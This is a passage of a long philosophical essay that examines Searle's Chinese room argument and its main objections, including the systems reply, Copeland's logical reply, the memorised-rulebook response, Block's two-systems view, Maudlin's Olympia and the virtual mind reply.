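# Does the Chinese room thought experiment count against Searle's argument rather than for it?

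## What happens in the Chinese room, and what did Searle conclude from it?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether running a computer program can be enough for understanding a language. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, concluded in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no program can produce understanding merely by running. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his article with comments from 27 researchers, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing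 research project of refuting Searle's argument.

Most people in the debate accept that the man understands no Chinese, but they disagree about whether this shows anything about programs. Searle thought it refuted the idea that minds are programs running on brains. Some of his critics think the same story supports that idea if we consider everything in the room, not only the man. Others think it is evidence for neither side. Much depends on details that short retellings leave out, starting with the software Searle had in mind.

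### Schank's restaurant stories

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale was writing programs that answered questions about short stories. The task is hard mainly because stories leave so much out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Readers will say he didn't eat the hamburger, though no sentence in the story states this. If the man is instead very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, readers will say he ate it, again without having read that anywhere.

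Schank's solution was the script, a stored outline of what normally happens in a familiar setting. In a restaurant, for example, a customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The group's Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, matched a story against such an outline and filled in the missing steps. In one demonstration, John orders a hot dog, learns that there are none, gets a burnt hamburger instead and leaves. SAM's output was that John had not paid, because he was angry that the hamburger was overdone. When asked whether John had sat down, which the story does not mention, SAM output "Probably."

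In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Schank and Abelson described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand." Searle took supporters of such work to claim that the machine literally understands the story, and that the machine and its program explain how people understand stories. He added in a footnote that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to either claim. The caution is fair, since a programmer may write "understand" and mean only "give sensible answers". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, had been less guarded. Searle cites them as claiming that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that human beings have, and says he likes how straightforward the claim is.

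Searle picked Schank's programs because he knew them best, but he didn't intend his argument to depend on how they worked. He thought it would also apply to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried out typed instructions about toy blocks, to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a conversation partner, and to any simulation of human mental life on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

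### Inside the room

Searle proposes to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. He imagines himself in the computer's place, locked alone in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with English instructions for relating its symbols to the earlier ones and for handing back certain shapes in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by calling them "formal".

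The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. He knows none of these names. The arrangement is the same as SAM's, except that a person does the Yale computer's work by hand.

Searle then supposes that, after a while, he gets so good at following the instructions, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. SAM, by contrast, could only answer some questions about a restaurant. The philosopher David Cole, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, objects that the conversation in the room is seriously underspecified, because Searle describes a program for restaurant stories but wants a conclusion about any program, including one that could discuss its breakfast or its opinion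 of Mao.

Retellings often drop the English half of the scenario, in which the people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, his native language. He answers these as well as any other native speaker would. To someone who sees only the slips of paper, his Chinese answers are just as good as his English ones. But he understands the English, while the Chinese is "so many meaningless squiggles" to him.

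The English questions are arguably worth keeping in the thought experiment because they show that the man can understand stories, so his failure with the Chinese does not come from some general incapacity. They also set the standard for "understanding", by which Searle means whatever the man has in the English case and lacks in the Chinese one. Since the answers are equally good in both languages, the two cases also cast doubt on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that we should count a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in written conversation.

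Critics had already told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that in some cases we have to decide whether to use the word. He agrees, but thinks this is beside the point because he needs only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. In his view, the programmed computer is like the adding machine and has no understanding at all, rather than a partial understanding like his of German.

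### Strong AI, computationalism and functionalism

Searle argues against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. "Strong" does not refer to how capable the machine is. He has no objection to weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them.

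Strong AI draws on a general theory of mind called computationalism, which holds that having a mind consists in running the right kind of computation. Searle summarizes the idea as "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware". If computationalism is correct, and a digital computer could run the right computation, then a computer running it would have a mind, and strong AI would be true. So a refutation of strong AI would also refute computationalism.

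Functionalists hold that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. A doorstop, for example, is anything that holds a door open, whether it is made of wood or brass. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play that role in us, but something else might play it in an extraterrestrial. Computationalism is narrower than functionalism because it adds that the roles are steps in a computation. A functionalist can deny this, for instance by holding that the relevant roles include interactions with the outside world.

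The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* treats the scenario as an intended counterexample to functionalism in general and to behaviourism, the view that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. Searle encourages this broad reading when he says that programs are what matter for functionalism, as they are for strong AI. That is true of computational functionalism, but not obviously of other kinds. A functionalist who cares about how a creature is connected to its surroundings, for example, might not see the man in the room as a problem for their view.

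### Running a program without knowing what it does

Searle says that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, he is an "instantiation" of the program, or, in the more common term, an implementation of it. A physical process implements a program when its steps reliably follow the program, including the steps it would have taken on other inputs. The requirement about other inputs excludes lucky matches. Suppose the man had no rules and just copied out that night's answers in order from a sheet. The slips under the door would look the same, but he would be implementing nothing of interest. If the questioners had asked about the tip instead of the hamburger, he would have copied out the same answers, whereas the rulebook would have let him produce a fitting reply.

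A person can carry out a program without knowing what it is for, as Turing had shown some thirty years before Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing's "Intelligent Machinery" (1948) describes a "paper machine" for playing chess, which was a list of simple steps in ordinary English that a human being carried out with pencil and paper. The operator did not have to know how to play chess, or even that he was playing it, and a string such as "N–QB7" could mean nothing to him. Turing had written similar English-language programs during the war for the human "computers" who worked on German ciphers, and they did not need to know what their procedures achieved.

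Anatoly Mickevich made the same point in "The Game", a Soviet story from 1961. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist takes this to prove that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

Paper chess leads less easily to that conclusion. An operator who does not know how to play chess is shut in a room, and an opponent outside slides moves under the door and is losing. Somebody or something seems to be playing chess well, and we may feel inclined to say that the player is the operator together with his instructions and notes. The paper machine shows that a task can get done even when the operator does not know how to do it, though whether understanding Chinese is like playing chess in this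 respect is a further question.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computational theories of mind, eventually argued that the room was not a genuine implementation of a program. In an exchange with Searle published in 1991, he held that in a genuine implementation the symbols must directly cause what happens next, with no person intervening. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument. Fodor's requirement does seem too strict. It would disqualify Turing's paper machine along with the Chinese room, even though the man in the room meets the ordinary condition for implementation, since the rules would have led him to different answers if the questions had been different.

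### The argument in premises

Philosophers call the argument based directly on the scenario the narrow argument, to distinguish it from Searle's more general argument that manipulating symbols by their shapes can never produce meaning. The narrow argument, slightly reworded from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that whatever runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
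2. I could run any program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Strong AI requires only that some program would produce understanding, so if Searle showed only that SAM leaves the man ignorant, a supporter could reply that a better program might succeed. He needs the result for every program, which is why he lets the programmers become as good as they like. He includes the word "thereby" because the man might already know Chinese or pick some up on the side, and that understanding would not come from the program. He says "could" because the claim is about what is possible in principle, and nobody expects a real person to finish the work in a lifetime. For this reason, some logicians have rebuilt the argument in the logic of possibility and necessity.

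Strong AI is a claim about computers, but Searle's evidence comes from a human being. He connects the two by saying that in the Chinese case he is the computer, and that any other computer has nothing more than he has in the case where he understands nothing. So if the program does not give him understanding, it will not give Schank's computer any either.

The argument appears valid, but the phrase "whatever runs it" is ambiguous between at least four things. It could mean the man, who carries out the steps, or the machine. At Yale the machine was a particular computer, but in the room it is harder to identify, because the man, his pencils and his paper all play a part in the work. The phrase could also mean the program, apart from anyone or anything that follows it, or the whole arrangement of man, rules, stored symbols and scratch paper in operation.

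The AI researchers themselves had not settled on one of these. The title of a 1978 paper by Schank attributes understanding to the group's computer, but the text, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, describes the program SAM as understanding stories. In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, grants that the man does not understand Chinese but contends that the process the man carries out may, provided it meets certain other conditions.

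Whether the premises are plausible depends on what "whatever runs it" means. If it means the man, premise 2 is about as secure as premises in philosophy get, but few supporters of strong AI would accept premise 1, just as few would say that a computer's processor chip understands the stories. If it means the whole arrangement, supporters do believe premise 1, but the man's report that he understands no Chinese does not obviously show that the whole arrangement understands none. The argument needs a single reading on which both premises are true. Those who give the systems reply, that the man is only a part and the whole system understands Chinese, deny that there is one, and Searle had an answer ready for them.

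### What Searle says he has shown

Searle states his conclusions more carefully than his reputation suggests. He takes the example to show that programs are not sufficient for understanding, because the program is running and there is no understanding. He also thinks that programs may have nothing to do with understanding, being neither necessary for it nor a significant contribution to it. He describes this second conclusion as suggested by the example, "though certainly not demonstrated".

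Searle compares the man's handling of Chinese with his handling of English. The man has everything a program could give him for Chinese, yet he understands none of it. He fully understands English, and nobody has yet offered a reason to suppose that a program is responsible. A computationalist will doubt that this comparison shows much, since the man's easy grasp of English is little evidence of what his brain is doing while he reads. On the computational view, his brain is running a program he is unaware of. Searle grants that this is an empirical possibility but objects that there is not the slightest reason to believe it.

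If programs are not sufficient for understanding, computationalism is false, because according to computationalism, running the right computation is all there is to having a mind. But a more modest theory would survive, on which the right computation is one ingredient of understanding and causal contact with hamburgers and restaurants is another. That theory is in danger only if programs are irrelevant to understanding, and Searle does not claim to have proved that they are.

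Searle says that machines can obviously think, since "We are precisely such machines." He thinks an artificial machine with a nervous system enough like ours could think too. Perhaps one with a quite different chemistry could as well, which he regards as an empirical question. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that we can correctly describe as running some program, because people fit that definition too. But he denies that anything could think or understand solely by running the right program.

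Searle concluded that the scenario counts against computationalism, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have defended him. The opposite view is that it supports computationalism, because the story describes a system that converses in Chinese as well as any native speaker by computation alone, and only one part of that system, the man, has been found not to understand Chinese. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes close to this view when he says that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". Or the scenario may support neither view, because a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read would presumably be just as ignorant of Chinese whether or not computationalism were true.

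## Does the man's ignorance show that the whole system understands nothing?

The most common answer to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the man, the rulebook, the symbols and the scratch paper together understand Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle was embarrassed to have to answer this, since he thought only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe this of a man and some "bits of paper".

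### The man as a processor

The reply is less odd than Searle makes it sound if we compare the room with an ordinary computer. A computer's processor, or CPU, is the chip that carries out instructions. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, stores the result and fetches the next. An instruction may do no more than copy a number from one place to another. The program and almost all the data are stored elsewhere in the machine. In the room, the man does the processor's job, the rulebook holds the program and the paper serves as memory.

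In *The mind as the software of the brain*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) notes that a computer's CPU is one chip among many on the main circuit board. If computers ever think, he says, their CPUs will be parts of thinking systems and will not themselves think. So a supporter of strong AI has no reason to be surprised that the man, who plays the role of the CPU, learns no Chinese.

Unlike a chip, the man is conscious and can tell us what he understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden thinks the story therefore leads us to look at everything from the position of the part that carries out the program, and so to miss the larger picture. William Rapaport's review of the 2002 anthology *Views into the Chinese Room* reports a blunter objection from John Haugeland, who wrote that Searle asks what it would be like to be the CPU of a mind, and that neither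 the question nor the answer is very interesting.

In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle still objected that the paper in the room adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Daniel Dennett replied that nobody had said it did, and that the claim was that the whole system has powers the man alone lacks. Dennett is right about what the claim was. Searle's remark would count against it only if understanding depended on powers like those of a brain, as Searle believes and computationalists deny.

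### From the part to the whole

Block separates two claims that people mean by the systems reply. The first is that we cannot infer from the man's ignorance that the system is ignorant too. The second is that the system does understand Chinese. In "The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View" (2002), the philosopher Jack Copeland accepts the first claim and takes no position on the second.

Copeland objects that Searle's argument is invalid, meaning its premise could be true and its conclusion false. The premise is that working with the symbols does not enable the man to understand Chinese. In a passage quoted in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1* (Restrepo, 2012), Copeland says the premise "by no means entails" that the work does not enable the system to understand. He calls his objection the logical reply, to distinguish it from the claim that the system does understand.

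A form of argument is invalid if some argument of that form has a true premise and a false conclusion. Copeland's *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993) gives the example of Bill, a cleaner who has never sold pyjamas to Korea, although the company that employs him may have sold plenty. Block reused the example with uranium instead of pyjamas. In Copeland's 2002 version, a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, but it does not follow that his organisation has none.

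The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but not yet buried*, finds the comparison with a company unfair. A company can own things because company law lets it act as a proxy for people, and no law does anything similar for the room. This is true, but the example only has to show that the form of Searle's argument is invalid, and one counterexample is enough for that. If Searle's step from the man to the whole system works for understanding but not for assets, some fact about understanding must explain why, and he has to add that fact to his premises.

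Damper also doubts that the logical reply is a separate objection. He argues that if the systems reply is only that understanding could belong to the system, then it already includes Copeland's point. This is partly a matter of labels, but the distinction is useful because Searle has a good complaint against people who say that the system does understand, and it does not apply to people who say only that he hasn't shown otherwise.

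In reply to defenders of neural networks (systems of simple units that switch one another on and off), Searle later imagined a gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players hand each other green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red tokens for signals that inhibit it, following lists of how many to pass to whom. No player learns any Chinese from this. But we are even less tempted than in the original case to infer that the gym as a whole learns none, because each player does so little of the work.

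Copeland adds that the players in the gym only simulate a network, so Searle must also show that if the simulation does not understand, neither does the network. Searle himself often points out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. If a storm can have properties that its simulation lacks, a network might too.

### Is the man the computer?

Restrepo thinks this line of criticism misidentifies the computer. In his version of Searle's argument, the computational view implies that anything that implements the right program understands Chinese, and the man implements it. This version of the argument is valid.

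Restrepo's main comparison is with a murder trial. A man has shot the milkman's son, and his lawyer tells the jury that the killer was the system of man and gun, whereas his client now sits before them empty-handed. No jury would accept this. Nor would we say that a cook doesn't cook because the recipe is in a book. Restrepo also imagines an employer refusing to pay one of the human "computers" of Turing's day because she, the office, the pencils and the erasers calculated the accounts together.

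These are good reasons to say that the man does the computing, but it is less clear that he should therefore be the one who comes to understand. When people shoot or calculate with tools, we rightly credit the person. Understanding Chinese, if computationalists are right, consists in a great many stored states and how they affect one another. In the room, most of those states are on paper, and the man has only one rule and a few shapes in mind at any moment. The physical process that follows the program is spread over him and the paper, so a computationalist can deny that he implements it on his own.

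This answer requires computationalists to explain which thing understands, rather than just say that whatever does the computing understands. The second part of Restrepo's argument also goes against Searle, since it is meant to show that the man does understand Chinese. Restrepo notes that his case is easier to make if the man has no paper, a version Searle had already considered in 1980.

### Memorising the rulebook

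Searle answers the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and all the Chinese symbols, and do every calculation in his head. The man can then work outdoors, and the system contains nothing that isn't in him. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because "the system is just a part of him".

This internalised room reverses the direction of Searle's argument. He originally argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, doesn't. Now that the system is part of the man, he argues from the ignorance of the whole to the ignorance of the part. Copeland points out that the new argument is valid if we add the premises that the memorised system is part of the man and that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Applied to understanding, the second premise means that I understand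 whatever any part of me understands.

Searle relies on this principle without arguing for it. It is false of parts in general, since I can't fit through a letterbox but my hand can. His argument therefore needs it to hold specifically for understanding, or for mental abilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland replied in 2002 that modules in our brains solve tensor equations, which enables us to catch cricket balls. Most cricketers have never studied tensor equations. If a fielder's brain solves them while he runs for the ball, part of him can do something that he can't.

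A defender of Searle could object that nothing in the fielder's head literally solves equations. A falling stone moves as certain equations require, but we don't say it solves them. Perhaps the brain, too, only behaves in a way that a mathematician could describe with tensors. The cricket example may therefore not persuade someone who already doubts that the brain really computes.

Copeland gave a stranger example in 1993. AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without damaging any of his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Formulas go in from a keyboard and proofs appear on a screen, and the man stares at them without understanding them. So a part of the man can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

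Damper finds this scenario, which in Copeland's 1993 book involves tensor equations, "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". It is implausible, but hardly more so than a man memorising a program for fluent Chinese and running it in his head. A better objection is that the man's cortex produces proofs without understanding logic. If so, the example refutes the principle for proving theorems but not for understanding.

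We can remove that objection by changing the example to suit Searle's own theory. Suppose that instead of using a program, the researchers grow a second, very small brain in a spare corner of the man's skull. It is biologically just like the brain of a Chinese speaker, and has its own keyboard and screen. Searle thinks that the right biology produces understanding, so he should agree that this tissue understands Chinese, though the man does not. If Searle replies that the tissue is inside the man but not part of him, he would have to explain why the same isn't true of the memorised system.

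Copeland points out that it would be disastrous for Searle to insist that the kidnapped man can prove the theorems because a part of him can. Searle would be overruling the man's sincere statement that he can't do the proofs. But Searle's evidence that there is no understanding in the Chinese case is the man's sincere statement that he doesn't understand the symbols. If a part of someone can make such a denial false, we can no longer trust the denial when the man has memorised the rulebook.

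Still, the principle has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Searle's move with the extended mind, an idea Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has lost much of his memory and regains some of his ability to recall things by writing them in a notebook. If moving information out of the head can preserve an ability, then moving it into the head should give the man whatever ability the larger system had.

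But Otto's notebook helps him because he can read it and act on what he reads. The man's memorised rules aren't connected in this way to the rest of what he knows, and he can't learn from them which symbol means hamburger. Maybe the principle is true only of parts whose information the rest of the person can use. Searle's man can't use the information in his rules, so we should expect the principle to fail in his case.

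### Jekyll, Hyde and a nine-to-five job

In 1980, McCarthy distinguished the man who has memorised the rules from the process the man carries out in his head. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll, and thought that Jekyll may understand Chinese. In Searle's case, McCarthy said, one of them "interprets a program specifying the other", whereas in Stevenson's story the two characters take turns with one body.

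"Interprets" here has its programming sense of reading a program step by step and carrying it out, which does not involve finding out what the program is about. Hyde can therefore carry out every step of Jekyll's thinking without sharing any of his thoughts. McCarthy also required Jekyll to meet further conditions, so he was not saying that every process that produces good Chinese would understand it.

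Block argues that after the man memorises the rulebook, the parts of the system other than the processor are still there, though harder to see. The man used to copy symbols from one piece of scratch paper to another, and now he copies them between mental stand-ins for those pieces of paper. So he does the processor's job and also simulates the rest of the machine. If the original system understood Chinese, Block argues, so does this one, and the man's body now houses two thinking systems. The English system runs the Chinese system but is not aware of the Chinese system's thoughts.

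To show the division of labour between you and the program, Block makes it a nine-to-five job. From Monday morning you follow the program, putting all your effort into working out what it tells you to do. If someone speaks to you in English during working hours, you ask them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or you say a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase that the Chinese speaker described by the program once memorised. You may not even recognise it as English. You sometimes look at your watch, but this isn't part of the program, just as the heat a computer gives off isn't part of its program. At five o'clock you stop, and Chinese sounds like noise to you again.

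Block reads Searle as arguing that the Chinese system has no thoughts because the man in the room is not aware of any. Block calls this argument invalid and points to people with multiple personalities, one of which often knows nothing of the others. The comparison shows that one personality's ignorance does not prove that a body contains no other thoughts. But it can't show that a program would produce thoughts, because each personality has a living human brain behind it, and Searle never doubted that such brains can produce them.

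Harnad takes Searle's side here. Damper quotes him as calling talk of a second system inside the man "ad hoc", meaning invented only to save the theory. Yet Harnad adds that such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof", which is all Copeland set out to show.

Another worry about the two-systems view is what it commits us to. In *chinese room thought experiments* (2022), the philosopher Alexander Pruss considers the claim that there are two persons in one body. This claim conflicts with animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal, because there is only one animal there. It also turns persons into software processes, so a person would stop existing whenever the process paused.

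Pruss argues that if we say instead that there is one person with two centres of thought, we must decide what counts as one piece of hardware, and he sees no way to decide this for processes that keep switching between processor cores. He notes that these problems arise for any computer that runs several intelligent processes, with or without a Chinese room. They make Block's positive view harder to accept, but they don't help Searle infer the system's ignorance from the man's.

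### Squiggles and stomachs

Searle knew of a version of the two-systems view before he published, and he answered that the two systems are not remotely alike. The English system, he said, knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

This is a fair description of the man, but Searle gives no reason to think that it also fits the Chinese system. His next sentence changes the subject from the system to "he" and mentions rules in English, which the man reads. A supporter of the systems reply would say that the Chinese system knows about the burnt hamburger and has never noticed a squiggle, much as someone reading a newspaper knows about the election without noticing their neurons. Searle's contrast still raises a hard question that the systems reply does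 not answer, namely what makes any state of the Chinese system about hamburgers.

Searle also argues that the systems reply would attribute minds to far too many things. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between is enough for a system to understand, then the stomach, heart and liver understand too, since at some level of description they process information and run any number of programs. He doesn't think it helps to say that the stomach takes in food while the Chinese system takes in information, because the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man either, and outsiders could treat what goes into his stomach as information if they wanted to.

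Searle's stomach example works against the view that every program is a mind. But strong AI is the view that the right program is a mind, and the stomach isn't running that program. It will not produce a fitting answer to a question about hamburgers, in Chinese or in any code fixed in advance. An observer could make up an interpretation of its output afterwards, but that interpretation would fail for other questions, just as the man would if he were copying from a sheet of ready-made answers.

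Mark Bishop's chapter in the 2002 anthology makes a more careful argument similar to the stomach objection. He argues that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program running on a given input. Rapaport answers that a system does not become a thinker by doing part of what a thinker does.

Searle's other example was the thermostat, which McCarthy had said could have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory which denies this is false. McCarthy answered that he had not meant all machinery. He said we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where doing so is the best way to express what we know about it, as when we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared the thermostat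 to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need them if we only counted sets that small, but they belong in the number system because we also count larger sets.

That is a sensible defence of talking that way, but Searle wanted to know whether the thermostat really believes anything, and the usefulness of the talk doesn't answer that question. Either way, someone can hold that the Chinese system understands and that thermostats have no beliefs.

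### Who begs the question?

Searle's best-known complaint about the systems reply is that it "simply begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese." As far as he can tell, the only reason to believe in a second system that understands is that a program produces answers that would fool a native speaker. But the thought experiment was supposed to test whether this is enough for understanding.

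Searle is right that a computationalist begs the question by saying that the system must understand because it runs the right program. That repeats the theory without supporting it, and Copeland agrees. But Copeland doesn't claim that the system understands, so the objection doesn't apply to him. It does apply to Searle's own claim that the system doesn't understand, which rests on the principle that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Searle gave no argument for that principle.

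Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, tries to state the systems reply without begging the question. He breaks the story into six statements, including that the man knows no Chinese and that he handles the symbols as well as a fluent speaker. The argument then needs two more premises. The first is that all six statements could be true together. The second is that if they could, syntax is not sufficient for mental content, that is, manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.

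Shaffer thinks there are two familiar ways to resist Searle's argument. One is to say that the man does know Chinese in some sense, so the story contradicts itself. The other is to accept the story and say that the room understands Chinese. He thinks both beg the question, because the only reason to believe either is that the symbol manipulation matches a native speaker's.

Shaffer himself suggests asking how strong Searle's second premise is. He takes it to say that there is no possible world in which the man is ignorant and syntax is sufficient for meaning. He then describes a world like ours except perhaps for one law of nature, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, much as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. The man in that world might be ignorant because his system isn't rich enough, though he would understand with a richer one. Since nothing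 in this description is contradictory, Shaffer concludes that Searle's premise is false, and that we can reject the argument without claiming that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle does not make the mistake. The scope of a word like "necessarily" is the part of a sentence it applies to, and it could matter here. If strong AI says that the right program guarantees understanding in every possible world, Searle needs only one possible case in which something runs the program without understanding, and doesn't have to show that meaning never emerges from symbols.

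On that reading, Shaffer's imaginary world does not weaken Searle's argument. It may even support it, because the program there produces understanding only with the help of a special law, and Searle always denied that a program could do so alone. Shaffer also lets the man understand once the program is rich enough, while Searle says that he could run any program and still not understand. Shaffer's example would be more persuasive if the room came to understand and the man never did. Shaffer says that the same point would hold for the room, but that change makes his objection very close to Copeland's.

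So Nute may well be right about Shaffer, but Searle still has to produce his one case. He has described a man who does not understand, but his argument works only if the thing that runs the program is what fails to understand. If the whole system runs the program, the argument still has the gap that Copeland found.

Searle set out to refute a theory, so he has to show that if the man understands nothing, neither does the whole system. Having the man memorise the rulebook doesn't show this. The systems reply therefore removes his support for saying that the system understands nothing, but it doesn't yet give us a reason to think that the system understands something. Copeland's objection would be just as good if the room were as mindless as an adding machine, and he thinks that Schank's program SAM understood none of its stories.

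## If anyone in the room understands Chinese, who is it?

The systems reply becomes awkward to state once the man has memorised the rulebook and left the room. He is then all that remains of the system, yet supporters of the reply have to say that the system understands Chinese while he does not. Supporters of the virtual mind reply avoid this problem by saying that running the right program creates a mind, and that this mind understands Chinese, rather than the man, the room or the two together.

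### A mind distinct from the room

The word "virtual" comes from computing. A computer's circuits only open and close electrical gates, but we can also describe them as running a word processor. On that description there are documents and margins, though nobody would find a margin by inspecting the circuits. A virtual mind would likewise exist because a program was running, and nobody would find it by looking at the parts.

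The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares virtual minds with characters in a video game. One character may be clever and understand Chinese while another is stupid and speaks only English. The console runs both characters, but it can't be both clever and stupid, so these traits belong to the characters and not the console.

Margaret Boden similarly argued in 1988 that we don't say a brain understands English or sees bean sprouts, because people do these things, though they need brains to do them. Someone who accepts the virtual mind reply can say that the Chinese speaker is related to the room roughly as you are to your brain.

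Some supporters of the systems reply may feel that this is what they meant all along. Both groups deny that we can infer from the man's ignorance that there is no understanding, but they differ over what strong AI should claim. The first premise of Searle's narrow argument is that, if strong AI is true, whatever runs the program understands Chinese, whether that is the man or the whole arrangement. Supporters of the virtual mind reply reject this premise. In their view, strong AI should claim only that there is a program such that, whenever something runs it, someone comes to understand Chinese.

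To refute that claim, Searle would have to show that the program could run without anyone coming to understand Chinese. The man can't establish this by reporting that he doesn't understand it himself.

### From Minsky to Maudlin

Several researchers suggested this idea in the comments published with Searle's article in 1980. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, considered a mind split into two parts, one of which merely does some "causal housekeeping" for the other, and supposed that each part would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher compared the case to multiple personality. Robert Wilensky thought Searle had confused the experiences of one system with those of the system that implements it. McCarthy's Dr Jekyll, the process that may understand Chinese in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, is a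 similar idea.

Minsky's remark about time scales answers a common worry about the room. A man working with pencil and paper might need years to produce one sentence, and it is hard to imagine anyone thinking that slowly. But the virtual speaker, if there is one, need not notice the delay, because everything in her mental life would slow down together.

Maudlin (1989) takes the idea further in *Computation and Consciousness*. He says a computer could perform one step every thousand years, and spend most of the time between steps in pieces, without changing the computation. If the computation is enough for consciousness, it is still enough at that speed. Maudlin finds this very odd but doesn't see how to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

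Maudlin's main complaint is that Searle assumes any understanding produced by the man's work would belong to the man. Searle assumes this because the man is plainly the kind of thing that can be conscious. When the man turns out not to understand Chinese, Searle concludes that there is no understanding at all.

The assumption is easier to see if we replace understanding with pain. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always creates the experience of a toothache, and a man in a room runs it by hand. We would not expect his tooth to start hurting. If the theory is true, there is a toothache that he doesn't feel. Maudlin explains that, on this theory, the man's own consciousness comes from the activity of his neurons, and the toothache from the computation he performs with the cards. Maudlin sees no reason why the two should combine into one self. He writes that Searle has done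 nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist at the same time and share no experiences.

A healthy tooth is therefore not evidence for or against the toothache theory. Most of us would be reluctant to believe that shuffling cards could cause pain, but Maudlin gives this reluctance no weight. He is just as baffled by how electrical and chemical impulses in neurons could produce a toothache, and we know that they do.

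But Maudlin's toothache room takes up a few paragraphs of an article meant to refute the computational theory of consciousness in another way. Maudlin imagines a machine called Olympia, which does as little as possible while running a program. An arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling some and emptying others, as the program requires for one particular starting arrangement of the water. The arm by itself resembles a man copying answers from a prepared sheet, since it would do the same whatever was in the troughs. So Maudlin attaches a clockwork computer to each trough and jams it with a block of wood. If the water level in a trough were different, the block would come out and that computer would take over. The machine would now respond correctly to other inputs, so it is running the program, but on this occasion none of the clockwork moves.

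Computationalists must say that the arm may be conscious with the clockwork attached but is not conscious without it. But the same physical activity occurs in both cases, and Maudlin thinks that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. If he is right, consciousness can't depend on the computation. Computationalists might reply that the idle clockwork does matter. Maudlin's case against computationalism does not depend on what a human operator would notice, as he thought Searle's did.

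### Whose breakfast?

David Cole developed the virtual mind reply in papers from 1991 and 1994. He complains that Searle says too little about what kind of conversation takes place in the room, and this matters a good deal here. SAM's answers about restaurant customers do not seem to belong to anyone in particular, but people who talk freely with a stranger usually ask about the stranger.

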